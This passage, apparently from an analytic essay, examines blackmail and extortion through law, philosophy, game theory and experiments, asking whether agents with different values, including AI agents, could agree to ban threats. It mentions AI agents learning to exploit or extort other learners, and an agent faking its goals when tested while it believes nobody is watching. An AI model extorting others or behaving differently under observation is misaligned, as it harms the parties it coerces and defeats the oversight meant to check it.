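The inference can still be wrong. Berman imagines a close friend of the wife who believes she should know, but who needs money for his child's emergency operation. He tries to blackmail the husband, fails, and tells the wife with some relief. His disclosure is innocent even though he had offered to sell his silence. Another blackmailer might believe that Bob deserves to suffer and that either paying or being exposed would serve as punishment. Berman replies that she would have to punish Bob no more than he deserved, even though she would profit from a larger payment,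 and would need a reason to think it was her place to punish him.

*Blackmail, Subjectivity and Culpability* (2015) raises a different doubt about the inference. If the $1,000 is a real benefit to Alice, it is not obvious why she can't weigh it against the harm to Bob. The paper instead proposes a coercion account based on her intention. Alice's threat is useful to her only because exposure would hurt Bob, so she does more than foresee that harm. Many moral philosophers deny that an intention can make a permissible act impermissible. Even if they are right, the paper argues, a harmful intention can be relevant to what the law should punish.

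One difficult case is a journalist who is about to publish a damaging story and offers to drop it if the subject compensates him for the lost work. The paper counts the harm as intended, though it looks like a side effect of ordinary journalism, because the journalist mentions publication to give the subject a reason to pay. By that standard, a union that threatens to strike for higher wages also intends to harm the employer. The account therefore needs another reason to permit strikes, such as the workers' right to withhold their labour. It may also need one for lawsuits, if defendants settle partly to avoid legal costs.

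Gordon had earlier based a similar view on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm someone aims at is harder to justify than one they merely foresee. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, thinks the same intuition explains why the paradox persists. In many supposed puzzles, the threatened act is unlawful, though not criminal, so there is no paradox. In the remaining cases, people blame the blackmailer for aiming to do harm, even if the blackmailer reasonably believes that the harm is the lesser evil. Westen regards this as a misuse of ideas about purpose and motive that are valid elsewhere in law and morals, which would make some of the theories above attempts to justify a mistake. Westen expects the ban and the paradox to last until someone persuades lawmakers that these ideas are being misused.

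### The case for legal blackmail

Some libertarians reached that conclusion much earlier. Murray Rothbard wrote in 1962 that blackmail would be legal in a free society, and Eric Mack defended it in 1982. Its most persistent defender is the economist Walter Block, whose *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* treats the sale of silence as an ordinary trade. If Alice's silence is worth $5,000 to Bob and he pays her $1,000 for it, he gains $4,000. A robber sells victims something they already own, but Bob has no claim to Alice's silence. Block also compares blackmail to plea bargaining, since both combine a demand with a threat to do something lawful. In plea bargaining, a prosecutor offers a shorter sentence to a defendant who gives up the right to a trial.

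Current law also has some odd results. Alice may sell the story to a newspaper, which could hurt Bob far more than paying her would. Some targets might well be better off if they could lawfully outbid the newspaper. Dominiak and Wysocki (2025) note in *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail* that the same payment is legal if Bob approaches Alice first and offers to buy her silence.

Block's figure of $4,000 rests on his assumption that Alice would otherwise tell. If she looked into Bob's life only to sell him her silence, then without the option of blackmail he would have kept both his secret and his $1,000. Bob's preference for paying also doesn't settle how serious the offence is. Katz gives the example of a burglar who lets a man choose between being beaten and losing some keepsakes. The man prefers the beating, but Katz thinks the burglar deserves a heavier punishment for beating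 him than for taking the keepsakes. On this view, the law should judge Alice by the money she takes, even if Bob would rather lose it than be exposed. Lindgren objected that Katz simply assumes that exposing Bob would be at least a minor wrong.

Berman accepts that if the state may punish only violations of people's bodies and property, blackmail should be legal. Most theorists of criminal law reject that limit, so this argument for legalizing blackmail is unlikely to persuade anyone who isn't already a libertarian. Block's rule permits the wage strike and the lawsuit. It presumably also permits the private strike demand, unless the leader has broken an agreement with her members.

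Dominiak and Wysocki argue that even libertarians should want to ban some blackmail. If Alice threatens to tell Bob's wife but doesn't intend to, she is lying to get his money. That is fraud, which libertarians already oppose. The argument doesn't apply if Alice really will tell, although her threat is then more likely to end in harm. It might also apply to a union that bluffs about striking for higher wages. But Dominiak and Wysocki claim only that at least some blackmail is fraud, and they seem to be right about that.

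### Reasons that would apply to any agent

Gordon identifies a "central case" that both the economic and the moral accounts condemn, in which the blackmailer obtains a secret solely to make the target pay and does not otherwise want to reveal it. Apart from the use of a secret, this is simply extortion. Only some of the reasons for condemning it would apply to agents quite unlike humans.

Levy thinks blackmail should be a crime because, like stalking and harassment, it is likely to cause unusual fear and anxiety. Jeffrie Murphy objects that legal blackmail would reward strangers for prying into ordinary people's lives. Both reasons depend on human psychology and would mean little to an agent that felt no shame or fear and didn't mind what others knew about it. Berman's inference also relies on the fact that people find careful moral thinking hard and seldom do it unless they mean to act on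 the result. An agent that could do the same thinking instantly might know that it ought to speak and still sell its silence.

Waste matters to any agent with limited resources. Effort spent finding weaknesses, making threats credible and guarding against threats can't be used for anything else. Waste is a weak objection to a threat that takes almost no effort to make and always succeeds, but a much stronger one to threats that are carried out.

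Nozick's test is whether the target would be better off without the threatener, so it applies to any target with preferences, whether the threat concerns a marriage, a factory or something no human would value. Agents with different values may still disagree about what counts as being worse off. The test also doesn't show why an unproductive exchange deserves punishment. That requires another argument, and waste could be part of it.

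A threatener can also dominate a target that feels no shame. An agent that has paid once may have to pay again for as long as the threatener keeps the means to harm it, and it may have to plan everything else around that danger. This objection to blackmail would be weaker if the threatener could prove that it had given up those means, but that proof would also make the target more willing to pay, as it does with ransomware.

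## Could agents with different values agree on which threats to ban?

Agents that wanted to ban extortion would first have to agree on what it is, but threats have the same form as ordinary offers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry notes, a back-alley robber and a pharmaceutical company could both say "your money or your life". The difference is that the robber's victim would be safe without the robber, while the company's customer might die without the company.

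The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which is what would normally happen. If a robber will shoot Bob unless he hands over his money, refusing leaves Bob much worse off than on a normal evening, so the robber is making a threat. If Bob turns down a travel agent, he gets no holiday, but he wasn't going to get a free one anyway, so the agent is making an offer. This method works well only when people agree about what is normal.

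### Nozick's two baselines

Most of the modern debate goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Roughly, Alice coerces Bob if she tries to stop him from doing something by telling him she will make it worse for him if he does it, and he believes her and gives it up at least partly for that reason. On this definition, coercion always succeeds. Other philosophers treat it as a technique that can fail. Their view suits a ban better, because failed threats are the ones that threateners may carry out.

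Nozick compared the threatened consequence with the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. The two differ in his best-known example. A slave owner beats a slave every morning. One day he says he will skip the next day's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* explains that Nozick chose between the two baselines by asking which course of events the recipient would prefer. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so by this test the owner is threatening him.

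Michael Gorr proposed relying on the recipient's preferences in every case. But customers would prefer free electricity, so on this view a company that cut off people who didn't pay would seem to be coercing them. Gorr accepted some conclusions of this kind. He would call it coercion if Jones strongly disapproved of Smith's television habits and Smith offered to change them for a fee, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

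Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline instead. He considered a proposal coercive if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights, and if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. This may be the most workable test for people who share a legal system. Others want a definition that doesn't depend on morality. David Zimmerman, for instance, compared threats with what would normally happen, and in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) he traced the wrong of coercion to the loss of freedom.

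Either baseline would cause problems for a ban. If the baseline is what usually happens, an agent that harms others every day can demand payment to stop for a day without breaking the ban, and it may start harming them so that it can do this. If the baseline is what ought to happen, the agents have to agree about rights, and agents with very different values may not.

### Alice and the animals

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example for Forethought, Alice threatens to mistreat animals that Bob cares about unless he gives her resources. Suppose Bob values his situation at 100, the mistreatment would lower this by 40, and Alice demands 10. In the original version, mistreating the animals would leave Alice 2 worse off, and she would do it only to pressure Bob. Now suppose it would leave her 2 better off, perhaps because it makes her food cheaper, and she would do it even if Bob didn't exist.

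| What happens | Value to Bob in the original | Value to Bob if Alice would do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Alice never existed | 100 | 100 |
| Alice ignores Bob and pursues her own ends | 100 | 60 |
| Bob pays | 90 | 90 |
| Bob refuses and Alice mistreats the animals | 60 | 60 |

In the original version, Bob ends up worse off after paying than if Alice had ignored him or had never existed. The altered version looks like a good trade, because paying leaves Bob 30 better off than if Alice had ignored him, and Alice gains 8 by receiving 10 and giving up 2. Bob is still 10 worse off, however, than if she had never existed.

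A ban on Alice's offer in the altered version would leave Bob with 60 instead of 90, unless it also stopped her from mistreating the animals. Alice sees nothing wrong with how she treats them, so she would probably want something in return for agreeing to stop. The ban could also prevent some of the moral trades that Moorhouse and MacAskill hope for. Their examples include paying to free a caged bird and buying a plot of rainforest to save it from loggers.

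The two versions can be hard to tell apart. In the original, the dealer catches birds only so that people will pay him to free them, whereas in the altered version he supplies people who like birdsong. A dealer with both kinds of customer might catch a few more birds than he would for the birdsong lovers alone, and only those extra birds would be a means of extortion.

### Three possible rules

The simplest rule would be a list of acts that nobody may threaten, such as killing, destroying property or causing severe suffering. An enforcer would need to know only what an agent threatened and whether it was on the list, but writing the list would be difficult. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly. A majority could also leave out harms that matter only to a minority. If most agents don't care about animals, the list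 they adopt would omit threats against animals that Bob would want to ban.

Another rule would depend on motive, specifically whether the agent would still do the harmful act if it could influence nobody. This is close to the baseline in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, and it separates the two versions of the animal example without anyone having to decide how animals should be treated. But an enforcer would have to know what Alice wants and what the act would cost her. Her past behaviour is useful evidence if she mistreated animals before she had heard of Bob. Otherwise, the enforcer might have to inspect her goals directly or test her in a setting where she believes nobody will respond, and she would have good reason to fake the result.

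The third rule, like Nozick's test for blackmail, would compare the target's position with what it would have been without the other agent. It would forbid a demand if the target ends up worse off by that comparison whether it gives in or refuses. An enforcer wouldn't need to know Alice's motives, but it would need to know how much Bob minds the mistreatment, and he could exaggerate. The enforcer would also have to work out what Bob's life would have been like without Alice, which becomes guesswork if they have dealt with each other for decades.

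Harry Frankfurt proposed a similar "subtraction baseline", which a university ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), describes as what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. It is somewhat unclear what to subtract. If we remove only Alice's proposal from the altered example, the animals still suffer and she is making Bob an offer, but if we remove Alice altogether, they don't suffer and she is making a threat.

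### Four difficult cases

A workable ban should allow ordinary bargaining, self-defence and its own enforcement, and be hard to evade. None of the rules achieves all of this without exceptions.

| Case | List of forbidden acts | Motive rule | Absence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing from trade | allowed unless listed | often forbidden | usually allowed |
| Threatening to retaliate against an attacker | forbidden if the act is listed | forbidden if retaliation is costly | usually allowed |
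| The ban's own penalties | forbidden if the act is listed | forbidden if punishing is costly | forbidden |
| Changing goals to want the harmful act | no effect | allowed | forbidden |

Suppose Alice sells Bob grain at a profit and says she will stop unless he pays more. She wouldn't give up a profitable sale if doing so had no effect on the price, so the motive rule forbids her threat, along with a lot of ordinary haggling. The absence rule allows it, because without Alice, Bob would never have had her grain. Frankfurt likewise thought that a merchant who raises prices is only making a worse offer, unless the buyer badly needs the goods, can't easily get them elsewhere, and faces an unfair price. According to Kiener, Zimmerman made an exception for a proposer who actively keeps the other party from something better, such as an employer who offers badly paid work while stopping people from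 finding other jobs. An enforcer could apply Zimmerman's exception more easily, because it can observe the obstruction without deciding what price is fair.

Threats of retaliation raise a similar problem. If Bob threatens to destroy some of Alice's money at a cost to himself if she attacks him, he is threatening something he would do only to influence her. The motive rule forbids his deterrent as well as her extortion. The absence rule allows his threat, because if she leaves him alone she is no worse off than if he didn't exist. But this assumes that they aren't competing for anything. If Alice would have owned Bob's land had he not existed, she is worse off whenever he defends it. They may also disagree about who the attacker is. Bob could see Alice's farm as an attack on the animals and call his threat to burn it down retaliation.

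The motive rule also forbids the ban's own penalties, because punishing Alice leaves the enforcer worse off and serves only to influence her and others like her. The absence rule forbids them too, because without the enforcer she could extort Bob freely. Both rules would need an exemption for lawful penalties, and so would a list that included fines or confiscation. Consent is probably the best basis for an exemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person may want the criminal law to apply to them because others will then be less wary of dealing with them. But an agent that expects to gain from extortion may refuse to sign, and the others would have to justify punishing it on some other ground.

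The goal-changing agent comes from an argument about deterrence. MacIntosh (2022), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, imagines a leader who wants to minimise harm and faces an enemy who can detect bluffs. Only a sincere intention to retaliate will deter the enemy. But retaliating after an attack would add to the harm, so a leader who cares only about minimising harm can't sincerely intend it. MacIntosh proposes that the leader first acquire a new aim that retaliation would serve. Many philosophers would call this bad faith, but MacIntosh argues that their view leads to contradictions.

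Alice could use the same method by changing her goals so that she really wants to mistreat animals. This would turn the original example into the altered one, and the motive rule would then let her charge Bob for stopping. An enforcer could apply the rule to the change itself and ask whether she would have made it if it could influence nobody, but that would require a record of her earlier goals and her reasons for giving them up. She could also get around a rule about her own goals by creating another agent that wanted to mistreat animals from the start. Banning every strategic change of goals would go too far, because MacIntosh recommends such changes as a way to keep promises. A list avoids the problem because it applies whether or not Alice wants to do a listed act.

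### Gauthier's refusal to bargain under coercion

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that rational agents could settle on a baseline without sharing any moral values. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that they should be "constrained maximisers", who keep agreements with others of the same kind even when they would gain by breaking them. But the agreements they reach depend on their starting positions. Lehning's *Right Constraints?* quotes Gauthier's view that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position".

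Alice's button shows how much the starting position matters. If she and Bob bargain from the outcome in which she has pressed it ($9,500 for her and nothing for him) and share the gains from avoiding it equally, each gains $5,250. Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250. If they bargain from a world without the threat, both keep their $10,000. Gauthier required the second kind of starting point. Nobody may bring to the table an advantage gained by making others worse off, where the comparison is with how they would have fared without any interaction. (An agent may still worsen another's position to avoid worsening its own.)

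One objection is that constrained maximisation rewards threats. If Bob reliably keeps his agreements, Alice has an incentive to coerce him before they negotiate. Gauthier replies that rational agents refuse to cooperate on terms set by coercion, so Alice would gain nothing by coercing Bob.

A related objection is that an agent able to bind itself to a promise can bind itself to a threat by the same reasoning. Gauthier once accepted this and defended nuclear deterrence on that basis, but he withdrew the defence in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). His new test is whether carrying out a commitment leaves the agent better off than if it had never made one. A farmer who gets help with his harvest by promising to help his neighbour later passes the test, because keeping the promise still leaves him better off than harvesting alone. Alice fails it, because if Bob refuses and she presses the button,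 she is $500 worse off than if she had never threatened him. She therefore has no good reason to press it, and if she knows this, she can't sincerely threaten to.

The test also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, mutual help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while working alone is worth 5. Promising to help is worth 6.4 on average, but the neighbour will cooperate only if the promise is unconditional. If mutual help turns out to be worth nothing, the farmer would do better to break the promise, so he can't sincerely make it.

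Gauthier's solution is to judge whole policies instead of single commitments, but this allows many threats again. If Alice threatens ten people for $1,000 each, and eight pay while two refuse, she makes $7,000 after the cost of pressing the button twice, so pressing it is part of a policy that has left her better off. Gauthier still excludes "apocalyptic" threats, which would lose the threatener more if carried out than the whole policy could gain. This would exclude Christiano's group that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets a larger share. Gauthier also suggests that threat policies might fail among fully rational agents, who could adopt policies of resistance, but doesn't develop the argument.

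MacIntosh doubts that the distinction between promises and threats holds. Once a commitment has influenced the other side, an agent with unchanged goals does better by dropping it, whether it was a promise or a threat. An agent that changes its goals to make its promises reliable can do the same for its threats.

One problem with refusing coerced terms is that Alice may insist on bargaining from the world with the button just as firmly as Bob insists on bargaining from the world without it. Rationality alone doesn't seem to favour him. Gauthier conceded that a weaker party may have to accept worse terms when the other side has better technology. The baseline also doesn't protect agents that have nothing to offer, since a powerful agent loses little if they refuse to cooperate with it.

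Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, criticises Gauthier's baseline by treating the definition of fairness as a coordination problem. On this view, agents may not need to find the one correct baseline if enough of them expect the others to use the same one. They would still disagree about which to choose, because in the button example the choice is worth $4,750 to Alice. Agents could probably agree most easily on a short list of severe harms that nearly everyone dislikes, but such a list would do little for an agent like Bob if few others cared about animals. Koons adds that subgroups can form coalitions, and a strong enough coalition might choose whichever baseline suited its members.

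## Do extortioners win if nobody punishes them?

Even without a ban, extortion might die out if it doesn't benefit the extortioner. Game theorists have studied this mainly with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores higher in any single round, whatever the other player does, but players who will meet again can reward cooperation. The best-known way to do this is tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

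Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described a family of strategies that are far from fair. Many people had concluded that fair strategies were best because tit for tat did so well in early computer tournaments. If Alice uses one of Press and Dyson's strategies against Bob, she ensures that her surplus over the 1 point from mutual defection is a fixed multiple of his. They call this multiple the extortion factor. Alice needs to remember only the last round, and Bob gains nothing by remembering more.

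### How Alice fixes the shares

Suppose Alice wants a factor of 3. After each round she subtracts three times Bob's surplus from her own, and the result determines how likely she is to cooperate in the next round.

| Who cooperated in the last round | Alice's points | Bob's points | Alice's surplus minus three times Bob's | Chance that Alice cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
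| Only Alice | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only Bob | 5 | 0 | +7 | 7/26 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice has just cooperated, she switches to defection with a chance of 4/26 or 13/26, in proportion to how far she has fallen short of her target. If she has just defected, she switches back with a chance of 7/26 or zero, in proportion to how far she is ahead of it. The number of switches in each direction can differ by at most one, so over a long game the shortfalls and leads cancel out on average, and her surplus is three times Bob's however he plays.

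If Bob always cooperates, only the rows in which he cooperates matter. Let v be the long-run share of rounds in which Alice cooperates too. At that share, she switches from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back, so 4v = 7(1 − v) and v = 7/11. Alice then averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73 points a round, while Bob averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91. Her surplus over the 1 point a round from mutual defection is 2.73, three times his 0.91. Bob can't do better against this strategy, and if he always defects, both get 1 point a round.

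As Alice raises her extortion factor, each further increase gains her less. A factor of 10 gives her 4.13 points and Bob 1.31. She can't get more than 4.33 however high she sets the factor, and as her score approaches that limit, Bob's reason to cooperate disappears.

Press and Dyson simulated games in which Bob changed his strategy in small steps, keeping any change that raised his own score, while Alice used a fixed strategy with an extortion factor of 5. In every run, Bob ended up cooperating fully and Alice got the highest score she could. They conclude that Alice doesn't need to adjust her strategy against such an opponent. But if Bob realises that she could change it, he may refuse to cooperate until she lowers the factor. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or make both of them worse off.

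This "extortion" differs from a demand backed by a threat of harm. Alice announces no demand, and the worst she can do is stop cooperating. Bob's 1.91 points are more than he would get if they never cooperated, so in effect she is taking most of the gains from a trade. In the button example, by contrast, meeting Alice leaves Bob worse off whether he pays or refuses. Defecting in the game also earns Alice more in that round, whereas pressing the button costs her $500. Research on these strategies therefore helps us understand stubborn bargaining, which is one part of extortion, but it provides little evidence about how often anyone would carry out a threat at a loss to themselves.

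### Extortioners who meet each other

If extortioners score well, more players should take up extortion, and extortioners will then meet each other more often. Adami and Hintze (2012) point out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that extortioners do badly together. They never cooperate after mutual defection, so any two of them end up with 1 point a round. With an extortion factor of 3, someone who always cooperated would average 1.91 points in a population of extortioners, nearly twice what the extortioners earn from each other. A lone extortioner among cooperators would average 3.73, while the cooperators would average 3. If these were the only two strategies, the population would balance with four extortioners in every nine players, and everyone would average about 2.5 points.

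Other strategies can upset this balance. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated populations whose members copy successful players and occasionally try new strategies. Extortion persisted only in very small populations, of up to about ten players, where beating one's opponent matters more than scoring well. In larger populations, it mainly broke up groups of defectors, which allowed more cooperative strategies to spread. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies*, found that selection replaces extortioners with "generous" strategies, which extortioners then can't easily displace. Players using generous strategies bear more of the loss than their opponents when payoffs fall short of full cooperation.

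Extortion's success partly depends on who meets whom and how players learn. In *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014), players interacted only with their neighbours in a network. Extortion still did badly when players copied successful neighbours, but it survived when each player switched to whichever strategy would earn more against its current neighbours. It even helped cooperators to survive, because a cooperator surrounded by extortioners still gains a little, while one surrounded by defectors only loses.

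Extortion does much better if the players come from two separate populations, such as hosts and their microbes, because extortioners then never play each other. In Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's model, neither population could extort the other if both adapted at the same speed. When the microbes adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts eventually took up extortion and received more than 90% of the surplus. Adapting slowly helped the hosts because a successful extortioner is tempted to defect all the time, which would give the microbes no reason to keep cooperating.

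Groups with fixed and different values seem closer to the case with two populations. If Alice wants only paperclips and Bob cares about animals, her success doesn't turn him into another paperclip maximiser, and agents that share her goal have little reason to extort each other. But agents with fixed values can still change tactics. Bob could take up extortion while continuing to care about animals, and several groups of extortioners with different values could limit each other's success. It is also unclear which side would adapt more slowly. And since the model keeps the size of each population fixed, it doesn't show what happens when extortioners gain a growing share of all resources.

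### Extorting only the weak

An extortioner can avoid losses against its own kind if it can recognise them. Adami and Hintze considered players with a shared tag who cooperate with each other but use a strategy related to extortion on everyone else, holding each opponent to 2 points a round. Against players who always defect, the tagged group takes over if it starts with more than 20% of the population. If its rivals can also recognise and cooperate with each other, it must start with more than 69%. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because outsiders can learn to imitate the tag.

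A player can also judge opponents by how they play. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament with 204 strategies and compared how often each one outscored its opponent with its overall score.

| Strategy | Matches won | Points per round | Rank by points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy, trained for high scores | 23% | 2.94 | 1 |
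| Tit for tat | 0% | 2.64 | 69 |
| Extortion with a factor of 2 | 85% | 1.82 | 200 |
| Extortion with a factor of 3 | 86% | 1.81 | 202 |
| Always defect | 93% | 1.81 | 203 |

Extorting everyone was nearly the worst policy in the tournament, since it led to mutual defection in about two thirds of rounds. But the top strategies cooperated with each other and behaved extortionately towards many of the weaker ones. This is bad news for weak agents. Extortion usually fails because extortioners ruin each other, and that doesn't happen if the strong don't extort each other.

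### What people do

Calculations of this kind assume that Bob gives in when doing so leaves him better off, but people often don't. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 German students each play 60 rounds for money against a computer program, without telling them what they were facing. Half played against extortionate programs and half against generous ones. In both cases a student could earn the most by always cooperating.

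The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortioners and in 67.7% against generous programs. Each extortionate program earned more than its human opponents but less than the generous programs did. The most extortionate program made 19.2 cents a round, and the most generous made 23.7 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students who faced extortioners refused to cooperate at all, while only one of the other thirty did. Students lost money by punishing extortioners this way. Against the most extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10% less lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

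However, extortion earned more than generosity in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a 2016 experiment in which people knew they were playing against a computer and had more time to learn. They ended up cooperating about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. One plausible reason is that there is little point in punishing a machine that can't learn from it. If so, an artificial agent that is known to be inflexible might extort people more easily than a human could.

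Power matters too. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), one player in each group could replace another member. Of 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 cents for the powerful players who did not extort, and their partners earned only 16.1 cents. (The extortioners chose to behave that way, so they may have differed from the others in other respects.)

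Human extortioners have had less success without an advantage of this kind. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) found that extortion was profitable only when the player who came out ahead received a €10 bonus. Such bonuses have real-world equivalents, since rivals for a job or a territory may care more about beating each other than about their total gains.

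### Machines that learn from each other

In some recent AI experiments, both sides learn. Meulemans and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents to take account of how their opponents learn. Against simple learners, these agents discovered strategies close to Press and Dyson's without being programmed to use them. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found something similar with a small language model. When two copies each learned only from their own results, they settled into mutual defection. But when one copy trained over a longer period and could observe the effects of the other's learning, it steered the other into an outcome the first could exploit.

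Extortion by both sides can have a better result. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, first trained agents to identify what sort of opponent they faced during a game and adapt to it. This made the agents easy to extort, and new agents learned to extort them. When two of these extortioners played each other and went on learning, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated.

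Two extortioners with fixed strategies would have stayed at mutual defection, so the good outcome seems to depend on both sides continuing to adapt. The result doesn't show that an agent could teach an extortioner to cooperate once the extortioner had fixed its policy. Surprisingly, when Weis and colleagues told agents who their opponents were, the agents no longer needed to adapt during the game and ended up defecting against each other.

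### A reputation for carrying out threats

With real threats, Alice can make up for what she loses by pressing the button only if doing so persuades later targets to pay. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten used a chain store example to show why this persuasion is difficult. The chain has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain decides whether to start a price war that would hurt them both.

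The chain has no later rivals to scare off in the twentieth town, so it won't fight there and the last rival can safely open a shop. Since that rival will open whatever happened before, a price war in the nineteenth town achieves nothing either. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. Selten accepted the logic but still found it more sensible for the chain to fight early on to scare off later rivals, and he called this conflict a paradox. If Alice threatened twenty people in turn, then by the same argument she would never press the button and nobody would pay.

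In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson replied that a small doubt about the extortioner is enough to change the result. Suppose Alice's targets think she might be a fanatic who always presses the button after a refusal. An ordinary Alice then has a reason to act like a fanatic, because backing down even once would show that she isn't one.

With the earlier figures, the last target pays if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice is a fanatic. The target before him pays at a lower chance, because even an ordinary Alice may press the button to keep the last target afraid. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, she does this just often enough to make the overall risk ten times the chance that she is a fanatic, so this target pays if that chance is above 1%. For the target before that, the threshold is 0.1%. If everyone initially puts the chance at 0.2%, the first eighteen targets pay, and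 Alice collects $18,000 without pressing the button.

This may explain how extortioners can profit from threats that would cost them money to carry out. The result requires that targets see what happened to earlier targets, and that Alice has enough targets left to make her reputation worth protecting. It also leaves out the trade she loses by being known for making threats. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann expects a record of threats to harm the threatener in most cases, but is far from sure, since a mafia may gain authority by carrying out its threats.

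### A reputation for refusing

Bob can use the same reasoning. Suppose he expects thirty threats over his lifetime, each demanding $1,000 and threatening $4,000 of damage. Paying every time would cost him $30,000. Refusing every time would cost him only $8,000 if threateners lose interest after carrying out two threats, but it is a bad policy if they never lose interest, because it would then cost him $120,000.

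A public promise to refuse can help, because breaking it would damage Bob's credibility. Baumann gives the example of the declared American policy of never paying ransoms to terrorists. But every potential target wants threateners to believe that it will refuse to pay, so the announcement alone is weak evidence that Bob will refuse. A record of refusals that hurt Bob is more convincing, unless he might also have paid in secret. A threatener he secretly paid may want to reveal the payment, since evidence that targets pay makes its next threat more profitable.

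Alice and Bob can end up in a long fight if both have reputations to protect. Kreps and Wilson also considered a long contest in which neither side knows whether the other will ever give way. It becomes a war of attrition, in which both keep taking losses in the hope that the other will stop first. Reputation may then prevent threats in the long run, but several threats may be carried out before it does. The side that others already believe to be stubborn has an advantage, as does the side that loses less in each round.

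### New names, copies and single encounters

If Alice can change her name freely, she can drop any name under which she failed to carry out a threat, so a clean record should not convince anyone that she has never backed down. She can also make threats under one name and trade under another, so that traders who avoid known extortioners will still deal with her. She would want to keep a name that people feared, but if any bluffer can use it, people will soon stop fearing it. Bob's record of refusal likewise protects him only if threateners can recognise him. Unique identifiers, which Hammond and colleagues suggest, would therefore help both Bob and any extortioner with a frightening record.

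Copies of an agent can share a reputation. If everyone knows that a thousand copies of Alice follow the same policy, one of them can spend $500 on pressing the button and make the threats of all the others more credible. One copy of Bob that refuses and suffers the consequences can protect the rest in the same way, but one that pays exposes them all to more threats. A threatener that obtained a copy of Bob wouldn't need to know his record. It could try thousands of demands on the copy in private until one worked, and then use that demand on Bob. If the copy refused every time, the threatener would have good reason to leave Bob alone.

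Reputation matters least when an encounter happens only once. If Alice and Bob will never meet again and nobody is watching, she gains nothing later by pressing the button and he gains nothing later by refusing. Reputation also matters little for the largest threats, since nobody can build a record of carrying out threats to destroy the world. Alice could carry out part of a threat to show that she is serious, but only if the threat can be divided. Baumann adds that this doesn't work if she could carry out the threat only long after the dispute is over.

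## Can an agent make itself not worth threatening?

An agent that could bind itself never to give in to threats, and prove it, wouldn't need a reputation for refusing. In the button example, if Alice knows that Bob will never pay, she can only lose money by threatening him. If every agent could do this, extortion might stop without collective enforcement.

### Why never giving in can fail

Bob has to bind himself not to pay and also convince Alice that he has. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that he is bluffing and will pay, she still expects to gain $100 from the threat. If she can't read his policy at all, she will probably judge him by how other targets behave.

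Alice may threaten Bob even if she can read his policy. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that Bob ignores Alice's commitments because she could otherwise exploit him. Alice can ignore Bob's policy for the same reason. If many targets give in to threats that nobody can call off, she may do best to commit to a threat without looking at his policy.

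The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If checking what the other has done takes time, each may learn of the other's demand only after making its own. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but that promise would encourage the other to demand more.

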